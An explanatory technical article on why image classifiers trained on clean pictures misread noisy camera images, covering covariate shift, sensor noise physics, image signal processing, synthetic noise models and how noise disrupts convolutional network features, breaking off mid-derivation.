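# Mismatch between camera images and a classifier's training data: the noisy stop sign

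## A camera, a classifier and the assumption between them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier in a vehicle may receive a picture of a road sign and output "stop", "yield" or another sign on its list. Engineers collect example pictures labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm fits the program to them, so the engineers don't write rules for telling the signs apart. The classifier usually works well on pictures that resemble the examples. It may work well or badly on pictures that differ from them, and engineers can't tell which from the examples alone.

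Suppose a team trains a sign classifier on clean images, meaning pictures with little blur, compression damage or noise (random variation in pixel values unrelated to the scene). When the team tests it on other clean images, it gets nearly all of them right. Another company supplies the car's camera, which produces grainy, noisy pictures at dusk. A passenger could easily read the word STOP in one of these pictures, but the classifier outputs "yield". The camera meets its specification and the classifier's test score is legitimate, but the two fail when used together.

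A similar failure is easy to produce with real equipment. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed ordinary photographs on a screen in a darkened room and photographed the screen with a camera on auto exposure. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, classified 86.3 percent of the original files correctly but only 32.2 percent of the new photographs. The pictures showed everyday objects instead of signs, and the experiment did not separate noise from brightness or blur, so it does not show how much of the drop noise alone would cause.

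### What training does and what a test score measures

To a classifier, a picture is an array of numbers, written x. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 numbers. The correct class is written y. For each class c the network computes a score z_c, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

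Here K is the number of classes. The classifier outputs the class with the largest p_c, and engineers often use that value as a measure of confidence.

The training set is a collection of labelled pictures. For each picture, the training algorithm computes a penalty, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The penalty is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, about 25 million of them in ResNet-50, to lower the average penalty over the training set.

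Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, drew attention to the assumptions behind this procedure. The penalty is smallest when the network puts 100 percent confidence in a training picture's label, even if the picture is ambiguous. Softmax has one output for each training class, and no step checks an input before it reaches the network. A sign classifier of this kind would therefore label a picture of pure static as some road sign.

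To find out how well training has worked, engineers hold back some of the labelled pictures as a test set. Accuracy is the fraction of those pictures that the classifier gets right. Because the network was not trained on them, a high score means it did not merely memorise its examples.

A current case is TS-1M, a collection of traffic sign pictures from around the world that Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled from public datasets and internet sources. It has 454 classes, with 1,033,947 pictures for training and 233,611 for testing. Some pictures are altered copies of others, so they kept each original and its copies on the same side of the split, because near-duplicates of training pictures in the test set would inflate the score. ResNet-50 scored 92.6 percent on the test pictures, and CLIP, which matches pictures with text, scored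 highest at 95.3 percent.

The test set is so large that which pictures happened to be chosen hardly affects CLIP's score. If the pictures were independent, the score's standard error would be about 0.04 of a percentage point. But the score is precise only for the population that both halves of the collection came from. That population, including how often each kind of picture occurs in it, is the training distribution. In TS-1M it includes some pictures with artificial blur and noise. Zhao and colleagues added these effects to a few percent of the pictures, and the test half has its share of them.

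Other training distributions are much narrower. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, for years a standard test in the field, came from about ten hours of driving video. The team recorded all of it in Germany, in daytime, over three months of 2010, using one model of camera on automatic exposure (Stallkamp 2011). INI, the institute in Bochum that hosts the benchmark, lists the best network at 99.71 percent accuracy and humans at 98.84 percent. On daytime pictures from that camera, then, the best network made fewer errors than the people in the comparison, but these scores don't cover night driving or other sensors.

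### One distribution for training and use

A classifier's test score predicts its accuracy on the road only if the pictures on the road come from the same distribution as those in the test set. According to Papernot, the designers of almost all machine learning algorithms assumed this. No algorithm could learn anything useful without some link between past and future examples, and the assumption is reasonable for many tasks, but it is false in the stop-sign case.

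Any difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it receives in use is a distribution shift. Some authors prefer "domain shift", as Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, do. Probability notation helps to separate the kinds. Write p(x) for how often each picture x turns up, and p(y | x) for the probability that the correct label is y, given the picture x. Under covariate shift the first changes and the second stays the same:

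p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_use(y | x)

*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives the definition in this form, using "source" for training and "target" for use. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat is still labeled "cat". Similarly, grainy pictures of stop signs were rare or absent in training but are common at dusk, and their correct label is "stop" in both cases.

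Distribution shift can take other forms. A car that leaves the motorway for a town encounters more stop signs, which changes the frequency of the labels. A country may also introduce a sign that is missing from the classifier's list, so any label the classifier gives that sign will be wrong.

Covariate shift can look harmless, because the right answers have not changed. A classifier that had learned the correct label for every possible picture would not suffer from it at all. Real classifiers approximate, and training pushes them to be accurate where the training pictures are dense. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier gets picture x wrong. Its overall error rate is then an average of e(x), weighted by how often each picture occurs:

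error rate = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Suppose a hypothetical classifier errs on 2 percent of clean pictures and 40 percent of noisy ones. If 1 percent of the test pictures are noisy, its measured error rate is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40, or about 2.4 percent. With a camera that produces noisy pictures half the time, the same classifier has an error rate of 21 percent, even though its error rate on each kind of picture is unchanged. Its weakness on noisy pictures barely affected the test result because so few of the test pictures were noisy.

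Covariate shift is an idealisation that fits mild noise better than severe noise. With enough noise, the same array of pixels could have come from a stop sign or from something else, and p(y | x) then depends on the camera as well as on the picture. Baek and colleagues found that some of their photographs had lost the features a classifier would need. Training can't recover a label from such a picture, so the sensible response is to refuse to answer. The interesting cases are those with less noise, where a person can still read the sign.

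Not every shift ruins a classifier. Zhao and colleagues also ran a harder test on ten public sign datasets. For each dataset, they retrained the models without it and, if it came from a single region, without any other images from that region. Average accuracy was 93.5 percent for CLIP and 89.0 percent for ResNet-50, only two to four points below the ordinary test scores. The gap is a rough measure because the two tests use different images. Still, training on images from many countries, and presumably from many cameras, seems to protect a classifier considerably. The stop-sign classifier is vulnerable to noise because its training images were all clean.

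### From the scene to the vehicle's action

Between the sign and the brakes, a picture passes through several stages. Companies divide the work differently, but the arrangement below is typical.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Light from the sun, a street lamp or the headlights reflects off the sign | The road authority owns the sign; nobody controls the light |
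| Lens and sensor | The lens focuses the light and the sensor measures it, which gives a raw image | Camera supplier and sensor maker |
| Image signal processor (ISP) | Hardware or software turns the raw image into a finished picture | Image-quality team at the camera supplier or carmaker |
| File conversion | Software compresses, decodes, crops or resizes the picture | Software integration or data team |
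| Classifier | The network assigns the picture to a class | Machine learning team |
| Vehicle action | Other software uses the class to decide whether to warn, brake or carry on | Planning and control team |

The camera has more parts than the table shows. *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers* (Atif, 2023) separates the lens from the camera body, which includes a Bayer filter, the mosaic of colour filters over the pixels. Most of the noise enters at the sensor. The ISP can reduce it, but as Baek and colleagues point out, the electrical signal from the sensor limits what later processing can achieve. They also note that auto exposure is designed to produce pictures that please people. The machine learning team typically has no say in that choice and may not know about it.

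In a working vehicle, the classifier also works with other components at its stage. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) presents a system built for a small on-board computer. A detector first finds regions of the frame that may contain a sign, and a tracker follows each region from frame to frame. The software cuts out the region with some margin, resizes it and passes it to a ResNet-50 that chooses among 41 classes. The last step is a vote over the five most recent answers for the same sign, which fixes the label once enough of them agree with high enough confidence.

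This kind of voting can outweigh a single bad frame. It helps less with noise at dusk, which affects every frame of the approach and may push the classifier towards the same wrong answer each time. The detector can also miss a noisy sign, and then the classifier never receives an image of it.

The effect of the error depends on the last stage. A car that checks the classifier's answer against a map of known stop signs may stop anyway, while a car without such a check may drive through. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, published in March 2026 by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers crashes of Tesla cars that were using the company's camera-only driver-assistance software. It lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect that conditions had impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately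 before the collision. The agency moved the case up to an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation. The conditions were glare and airborne matter such as dust or fog. The report does not concern sign reading, so it is not an example of the noisy stop sign, but it does show that degraded images can pass through every stage of a system without being caught in time.

### How the problem became a safety topic

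Statisticians had studied covariate shift long before anyone connected it with cars. Around 2018, computer security researchers took it up, using road signs as their running example. They observed that a classifier may do badly merely because the camera in use differs from the one that took the training pictures. They added that an adversary who can alter the inputs can also exploit the assumption that inputs resemble the training data, for instance by changing a picture of a stop sign so slightly that a person notices nothing but the classifier outputs "yield". An input altered on purpose to make a model fail is now called an adversarial example.

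A year later, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) listed both problems under separate headings in a catalogue for engineers and lawyers. It classed noisy images, distribution shift and a lack of testing in realistic conditions as unintentional failures. Dim light or a small sensor alters the picture regardless of what the classifier computes, whereas an attacker searches for an alteration that changes the classifier's answer. That alteration can be much smaller than the random noise needed to do the same.

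Safety engineers have since adopted the statisticians' terms. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, treats corrupted images as a form of covariate shift that comes from either failing sensors or changes in outside conditions. In the stop-sign example, the source is outside conditions. The camera is working normally in poor light, so a check for broken hardware would find no fault.

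Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a report on a 2025 competition in robot perception, describes systems that are accurate on data like their training data but noticeably less reliable when sensors degrade or are configured differently. The best entries improved substantially on the organisers' baselines, and much of the gain came from how the teams trained their models rather than from new network designs alone. The organisers regard handling several shifts at once, such as a new viewpoint and a degraded sensor, as a major open challenge.

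## How a camera turns light into a noisy picture

Much of the grain in a picture of a stop sign at dusk comes from the light itself, so even a perfect camera would record it. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A pixel that receives 100 photons on average might receive 92 in one exposure and 107 in the next, a variation called shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here 10.

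The number of photons depends on the light, the exposure time, the lens and the size of the pixel. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) gives a formula for a scene that reflects 18 percent of the light, seen through a lens and colour filters that waste none of it:

N = k · E · t · p² / F²

E is the illumination in lux, t the exposure time in seconds, p the width of the pixel in metres, and F the f-number of the lens (its focal length divided by the width of its opening). For a green pixel, k is about 1.65 × 10¹⁴. In a car camera with pixels 3 micrometres wide, an f/1.8 lens and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, a green pixel receives at most about 2,300 photons at 500 lux, the level of a bright office. At 2 lux, late in the dusk, it receives at most about 9. Headlights can greatly increase the photon count, because road signs reflect their light back towards the car.

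A photodiode in each pixel converts some of the photons that hit it into electrons. The fraction it converts is its quantum efficiency. Which photons it converts is random too, so the electron count also follows a Poisson distribution, and the shot noise is the square root of the number of electrons detected.

Heat also frees electrons, even in complete darkness. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, report that this dark current doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. At that rate, a camera behind a windscreen would have roughly 30 to 100 times as much dark current at 65 °C as at 25 °C. These electrons build up with exposure time and have their own shot noise. They usually add little in an exposure of a few hundredths of a second, but they matter more when the sensor is hot and the scene is dark.

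### Reading out the pixel

When the exposure ends, the sensor turns each pixel's charge into a voltage, amplifies it and converts it to a whole number. The errors from these steps make up most of the read noise. One large source is the reset before each exposure, when a transistor sets the pixel to a reference voltage. Heat makes that voltage fluctuate by the equivalent of about 50 electrons, according to Konnik and Welsh, which would obscure a dim stop sign. Most high-performance sensors therefore measure each pixel twice, once after the reset and once after the exposure, and subtract the first value from the second. The amplifier inside the pixel adds about one electron of noise in the best sensors and more in ordinary industrial ones.

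Some errors are the same in every frame. Pixels differ in sensitivity, typically by 1 to 2 percent, and the pixels in a column may share an amplifier that reads slightly high or low, which leaves faint stripes. At 10,000 electrons, a 1 percent difference is 100 electrons, as much as the shot noise. Researchers disagree about how much this fixed-pattern noise still matters. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, calibrated four sensors, two in an iPhone and two in Sony cameras, and found it irrelevant. Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, models every pixel separately, arguing that small pixels are hard to manufacture identically. Zeng works on very dark scenes, where the pattern is more visible, so both may be right for the conditions they studied.

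Raising the amplifier's gain, which photographers set as ISO, brightens a dim picture. It also multiplies the noise along with the signal, as *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) explains, so the ratio between them does not improve. This applies only to noise that arises before the amplifier, since higher gain makes noise from later stages smaller relative to the signal.

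Finally, an analogue-to-digital converter rounds the voltage to one of a fixed number of levels (4,096 for a 12-bit converter). The rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.3 of a level, which is usually small compared with the other noise. The number of bits still matters when a model takes raw images as input. In *RAWild*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained object detectors on raw data and found that accuracy dropped sharply when the bit depth, the exposure or the colour of the light differed from the training conditions.

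### The noise on a stop sign

Shot noise and read noise are independent, so their variances add. For S detected electrons and read noise r, also in electrons:

σ = √(S + r²)

signal-to-noise ratio = S / σ

Konnik and Welsh include the noise from dark current in r, since it does not depend on the light either. The table applies the formula to one pixel on a stop sign, with r = 3. The last column gives σ when gain has brought the pixel to mid-grey, which is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On that scale, σ is 0.5 divided by the ratio. All the figures are illustrative.

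| Electrons detected | σ in electrons | Signal-to-noise ratio | σ at mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.22 |

*Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* cites a rule of thumb that a picture becomes acceptable at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 and excellent at 40. The ratio in the first row is far above both thresholds, and the ratio in the second is just under 10. In the third row, read noise contributes 9 of the 19 units of variance, almost as much as shot noise. At 10,000 electrons, it contributes less than a thousandth of the variance.

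The same model shows how noise varies within a picture. If the gain turns each electron into g units of brightness, a pixel with S electrons has brightness x = gS. Its variance is g²(S + r²), which is the same as

variance = ax + b, with a = g and b = g²r²

In raw data, the noise variance rises linearly with brightness. In *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising*, Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades (2026) describe this as the simplest model in common use for raw images and note that researchers have proposed more complex ones for low light.

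In the 100-electron case, g is 0.005. In the green pixels, the white letters might have a brightness of 0.9 and the red paint 0.1. The formula then gives a σ of about 0.07 for the letters and 0.03 for the paint. The letters are noisier in absolute terms, but the paint has a worse signal-to-noise ratio, 3.7 compared with 13. Both values of σ are small compared with the 0.8 difference in brightness, so the word is easy to read. With a tenth of the light and ten times the gain, σ rises to 0.26 for the letters and 0.17 for the paint, and single pixels become unreliable. But averaging 16 neighbouring pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, provided the noise in each is independent. A person looking at the whole letter does something similar, which helps explain why the sign can still be legible.

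To measure a and b, engineers take pairs of pictures of an evenly lit card at many exposures. Subtracting one picture in a pair from the other removes the card and any fixed pattern, and half the variance of what remains is the noise variance at that brightness. A straight line fitted to noise variance against brightness has slope a and intercept b. Bhatt and Kaiser report that this line explained 99.95 percent of the variation for an iPhone 11 Pro at ISO 3200.

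The calibration holds only for the settings used to make it. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a separate fit for each ISO level and each colour of pixel, and notes that cameras use many ISO values between the calibrated ones. When there is no card to photograph, the slope can be estimated from ordinary pictures. In *MERIT*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare brightness with variance across patches with little texture, where most of the variation is noise.

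### Longer exposures and motion blur

Gain can't add light, so a camera with a fixed lens needs a longer exposure to collect more photons. On a moving car this causes blur. A sign at distance Z ahead and X to the side appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. As the car approaches at speed v, Z shrinks and the sign slides outwards at

fXv / Z² pixels per second

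Suppose the sign is 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side, the car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the focal length is 2,000 pixels. The sign moves across the image at 2,000 × 3 × 15 / 400, or 225 pixels a second. A 10-millisecond exposure smears it by about 2 pixels, and a 30-millisecond exposure by about 7. A sign 75 cm wide spans 75 pixels at this distance, so the longer smear is nearly a tenth of the sign's width and could fill the gaps inside the letters.

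Tripling the exposure triples the smear but improves the signal-to-noise ratio only by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The improvement is slightly larger in near darkness, where read noise matters more. There, going from 10 to 30 electrons raises the ratio from 2.3 to 4.8. Keeping the smear below one pixel would require an exposure shorter than 4.4 milliseconds.

Night scenes are harder still because they contain both very bright lights and dark objects. *ISETHDR* (2024) compares night driving pictures at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. Longer exposures made riders on the road easier to see, but at 40 milliseconds the flare from headlights behind them hid much of their outline. Many car sensors therefore take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. *SoK* (2024), a review of security in vehicle cameras, notes that this can leave artefacts on fast-moving objects because they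 change position between exposures.

Blur also appears to reduce detection in practice. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026), a detector using ordinary camera frames in low light found 43 percent of medium-sized objects that were nearly still, but only 19 percent of those moving more than 20 pixels per frame. A detector using an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, found 66 percent of the nearly still objects and 60 percent of the fast ones. The comparison is observational, so other differences between fast and slow objects may contribute, but long exposures would produce this kind of steady decline. At 30 frames a second, the sign in the example moves 7.5 pixels per frame.

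### What the image signal processor does to the noise

The noise in each pixel is independent, or nearly independent, of the noise in its neighbours until the ISP processes the image. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the ISP's usual steps in approximate order: demosaicing, denoising, white balance, colour correction, tone mapping and sharpening. The order varies, and *RAW-Adapter* (2025) puts noise reduction before demosaicing. Many of these steps are meant more to improve how the picture looks than to help machine vision.

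Under the Bayer filter, half the pixels measure only green, a quarter only red and a quarter only blue, so the ISP has to estimate the two missing colours at every pixel, a step called **demosaicing**. The simplest method estimates green at a red pixel by averaging its four green neighbours. If each neighbour has independent noise σ, the average has noise σ/2. The noise in the average has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour, because it contains a quarter of each one's noise, so a neighbour that is too bright tends to make the estimate too bright. Better methods, such as the one in *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), also use the other colours, so errors spread between colours too.

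**White balance and colour correction.** White balance multiplies each colour by its own factor so that grey objects look grey. An orange street lamp gives little blue light, so the blue factor is large and amplifies the blue noise. Colour correction then mixes the three colours to match a standard. A typical formula for the new red might be 1.6 times the old red, minus 0.4 times the green, minus 0.2 times the blue. If the noise in all three is equal and independent, this formula raises the noise in red by a factor of about 1.7. It also adds green noise to the red values with its sign reversed.

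**Denoising.** The ISP averages pixels that it estimates belong together. This removes much of the fine grain, but the remaining noise forms wider blotches, and faint detail may disappear with the grain. Because the ISP smooths plain areas strongly and areas near edges weakly, the remaining noise also depends on the scene's content, so a sign's background may be smooth while its letters are grainy.

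Raw values are proportional to light, but screens need a tone curve that lifts the shadows. With a common curve, y = x^(1/2.2), the image signal processor (ISP) multiplies small variations by 5.6 at a brightness of 0.01 and by 0.66 at a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that was weakest in the shadows can end up strongest there, so its variance no longer rises linearly with brightness. The curve also stretches downward errors more than upward ones, which makes the noise lopsided.

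**Sharpening and encoding.** A typical sharpening step subtracts a blurred copy from the picture and adds the difference back. If the blur is a plain average over 3 by 3 pixels and the ISP adds the whole difference, independent noise nearly doubles. The last step, as *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes it, reduces the values to 8 bits and compresses the file, often storing colour at lower resolution than brightness. Compression codes small blocks of pixels together, so its errors extend over many pixels. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) names compression as a frequent cause of correlated noise in finished pictures.

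Correlated noise is harder to average away. Averaging four pixels with independent noise halves the noise, but if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, 79 percent of it remains. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows*, cite measurements in which the correlated area ranges from a single pixel to more than 25 within one picture.

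### How well synthetic noise imitates a camera

Collecting noisy pictures from every camera is expensive, so researchers often make their own. The easiest way is to take a clean finished picture and add to each value an independent random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same σ everywhere. Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades call this an ideal testbed because it is so simple, but they say it differs substantially from the noise in modern photographs. The added noise has the same strength in shadows and highlights, no correlation between pixels or colours, and a symmetrical bell shape, while the noise in a camera's finished picture usually has none of these properties.

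Darkening a clean picture also imitates a real dark picture poorly because it reduces the noise as much as the signal. Dividing a 10,000-electron pixel by 100 also divides its noise by 100, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 100, whereas a pixel that really collected 100 electrons has a ratio of about 10. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference affects a person detector that works on raw images. The researchers converted bright raw pictures back into electron counts, thinned out the counts at random and added the sensor's noise. The detector's scores on these synthetic pictures were consistently closer to its scores on real dark pictures than its scores on simply darkened pictures were. On several measures, the real and synthetic results were statistically indistinguishable.

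Pais and colleagues then used the method to test light levels that were rare in the real data, which had fewer than 100 people at under 100 electrons per pixel. As the light dropped from 1,000 to 10 electrons per pixel, the detector's mean average precision, a score lowered by both missed people and false alarms, fell from 30 percent to 10 percent or less. Below 3.5 electrons, it found nobody. On the real test pictures, light level had seemed to hardly matter. The researchers did not raise the gain in this test, so the pictures became darker as well as noisier, and the fall is not due to noise alone.

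Even a model built on sensor physics can be inaccurate for a particular camera. Bhatt and Kaiser found that on iPhones the measured slope a levelled off at high ISO, which is physically impossible because higher gain must amplify the noise. After ruling out mistakes in their procedure, they photographed textured scenes at the same settings and found noise that was missing from the pictures of the card. The phone's ISP was evidently smoothing plain areas even in its raw files, and nobody could switch this off. The noise profile the phone writes into each file had the same flaw. They corrected the error by fitting the slope to the textured pictures at middle ISO settings and extending the trend.

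To measure the remaining gap, they ran one denoising network on real noisy pictures and on synthetic versions of the same scenes. They scored the results in decibels, a logarithmic scale where a drop of 3 decibels means about twice the squared error. For the iPhone's main camera, the network scored 25.9 on real noise but 31.2 on noise made from the phone's own profile, so the synthetic noise was much too easy to remove. With their corrected model, the score on synthetic noise fell to 27.8, which cut the gap from 5.3 to 1.9 decibels. On the Sony A7R III, whose existing profile was good, the gap barely changed, from 1.36 to 1.31. Careful calibration removes the large errors, but a gap of more than a decibel remained on three of the four sensors.

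Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, studied finished pictures from five phones instead of raw files. Their model first filters random numbers so that they are correlated across pixels and colours. It then converts each number into an error whose distribution depends on the brightness at that point, using distributions measured from pairs of clean and noisy pictures. When they removed the correlation between neighbouring pixels, the model's mismatch with real noise rose by 586 percent in spatial correlation and 770 percent in correlation between colours. When they kept the correlation but used a Gaussian with the right strength at each brightness, the mismatch in the distribution of errors more than doubled, because the real noise was skewed and had more extreme values than a Gaussian. Independent Gaussian noise added to a finished picture therefore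 lacks the right correlation and has the wrong distribution, even if its strength is right on average.

The full model still did not match real noise. A denoiser trained on its noise scored 0.72 decibels lower than one trained on real pairs, while those trained on noise from the neural generators in the comparison scored 1.06 to 2.79 decibels lower. A classifier may be more or less sensitive than a denoiser to the differences between simulated and real noise.

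Each fit also applies only to one camera and setting. Kim and colleagues found a distinct pattern of correlation in each of 34 combinations of phone and ISO, which they attribute to the phones' different ISPs. A fit can go out of date too. Bhatt and Kaiser warn that a software update could change how an iPhone smooths its raw files, and therefore change the noise they measured.

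## How noise changes a classifier's answer

A classifier combines thousands of pixels, and the noise in them is positive about as often as negative. These errors largely cancel when a person looks at a whole letter, but they cancel only partly in a neural network, because the network discards negative values before it has combined many pixels.

### A false edge on a flat surface

The early layers of an image network consist of small filters. Each filter multiplies the pixels in a small window by fixed weights and adds up the results, and the network repeats this at every position in the picture. Training sets the weights, and some filters usually become edge detectors. The hand-designed Sobel filter is a simple example of an edge detector. Its 3 by 3 window has weights of 1, 2 and 1 in the right column, −1, −2 and −1 in the left column, and zeros in the middle column.

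On the flat red face of a clean stop sign, all nine pixels have the same value, so the filter outputs 0. At a vertical edge between paint and lettering that differ by 0.8 in brightness, it outputs 4 × 0.8, or 3.2. Now add independent noise with σ = 0.1 to every pixel of the flat face. Each weight multiplies the noise in its pixel, and the variances add:

variance = (1² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 2² + 1²) σ² = 12σ²

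The output therefore has a standard deviation of √12 × 0.1, or about 0.35. Its mean is still 0, so averaging the outputs over the whole face would remove the noise.

Before that averaging, the network applies a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values alone. This zeroes about half the outputs and raises their mean above zero. For a Gaussian output with standard deviation s, the new mean is s/√(2π), which is about 0.14 here. If a later layer averages over more positions, the result gets closer to 0.14.

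Noisy paint with no edge produces an average edge signal of 0.14. That is small next to the 3.2 from a real edge, but real edges are thin and the noise is everywhere. In a region of 20 by 20 positions, a clean vertical edge produces 3.2 in two columns, or 40 of the 400 positions, so the average over the region is 0.32. The noisy paint's average is more than two fifths of that, so layers that summarise the region receive a substantial edge signal from a blank surface.

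A filter can suppress some of this false signal with a threshold. If the network subtracts 0.35 from the output before applying the rectifier, the false signal falls from 0.14 to 0.03. But training on clean pictures does little to create such a threshold, since a flat patch produces no output to suppress. A threshold that suits one noise level may fail at another. With σ = 0.2, the false signal is back at 0.14 even after subtracting 0.35.

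The calculation assumes independent noise, but an ISP leaves noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels. This correlation reduces the filter's false signal, because part of the noise cancels in the subtraction. The false signal drops to about 0.10 if every pair of the nine pixels has a correlation of 0.5. Filters that compare more distant pixels benefit less, because the correlation fades with distance, and a blotch about as wide as the filter can look like a real feature.

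### Statistics stored from clean pictures

Most convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, also contain batch normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each feature map, which is the output of one filter across the picture, and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both numbers from the current batch of pictures. In use, it applies values stored during training, so the answer for one picture doesn't depend on the others. These values suit clean pictures, so the next layer receives numbers centred on 0 with a spread of about 1, as it did in training.

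On noisy pictures they no longer fit. Suppose a feature map had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in training, and noise raises its mean by 0.14. After normalisation, the values centre on 0.7 instead of 0. If the feature was rare in clean pictures and its stored standard deviation was only 0.05, the same noise shifts the centre to 2.8. Normalisation therefore magnifies the false signal most in the feature maps that were quietest during training. (These figures are illustrative.)

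Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested how much of the damage comes from these stored values. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a version of its test pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. When they replaced the stored statistics with statistics from the corrupted pictures, without changing the filter weights or using labels, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 percent. The features the network needed must therefore have survived in many of the pictures it had been getting wrong. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports a large improvement using only a few corrupted pictures.

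Two more results support this explanation. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between the clean and corrupted statistics, averaged over the network's layers, and found that this distance correlated with the error rate. Within one kind of corruption, it predicted accuracy to within one or two percentage points. They also shuffled the corruptions so that every batch contained a mixture, and the benefit almost disappeared, as expected if no single set of statistics fits all of them. A camera at dusk is closer to the unshuffled case because the noise is similar from frame to frame.

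The problem also occurs in networks without batch normalisation. Networks that compute fresh statistics from each picture, or have no normalisation layers, did only slightly better than ResNet-50 with stored statistics and clearly worse than ResNet-50 with updated ones. Schneider and colleagues infer that the shift occurs in those networks too, but is harder to correct because the weights have absorbed it. *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares three normalisation methods and improves robustness to strong noise by correcting the shifted distributions at test time.

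The size of the training set also matters. Updating the statistics made almost no difference to a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it slightly harmed a larger one. Stale statistics are probably a bigger problem for a small network trained on one clean collection, such as the stop-sign classifier, than for a large model with varied training data.

### Fine detail

Noise affects the fine detail in a picture more than the coarse detail. The Fourier transform describes any picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that span the whole frame (low frequencies) to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). Most of the energy in a natural picture is in the low frequencies, but independent noise has the same energy at every frequency, so it is strongest relative to the picture in the finest patterns. The lower half of the frequencies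 in each direction contains only a quarter of the noise energy.

This matters because classifiers can use much finer detail than the large strokes that a person reads. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained and tested on ImageNet pictures whose low frequencies had been removed so severely that almost nothing remained visible. The network still classified about half of them correctly, so the fine patterns evidently carry information about the class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and clean pictures provide no evidence that noise can easily disrupt some of these patterns.

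Yin and colleagues tested which spatial frequencies an ordinary network is sensitive to by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always with the same total energy. The network, trained on clean images, made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some of these patterns cut accuracy below 30 percent, although they changed a pixel by only about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to a later summary of this line of work in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), networks biased towards low frequencies do better in high-frequency noise, and vice versa.

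Filtering out fine detail before a picture reaches the network gave only a small improvement in noise when Yin and colleagues tested it. They trained an ImageNet network behind a filter that, judging by its dimensions, passes only about 4 percent of the energy of independent noise. Its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 49.0 percent, compared with 44.9 percent for the ordinary network, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.2 to 70.8 percent. The improvement was probably small because a network trained on clean, blurred pictures comes to depend on the finest detail that the filter lets through. If so, sensitivity at fine scales is part of a more general problem, that training on clean pictures does not teach a network which small variations to ignore.

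Frequency does not explain everything either. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, it became worse at recognising pictures in fog. The finding about fine scales applies most directly to independent noise, and less to the blotchy noise left after an ISP's smoothing. In one test with noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the network trained on clean images had less than half the error rate of a network trained on independent noise, so training on one kind of noise can make a classifier worse at handling another.

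### From distance to error rate

False edges and fragile details change the scores inside the network, but the label changes only if the wrong class overtakes the right one. How often this happens is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixels. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters:

z_stop − z_yield = w · x + b

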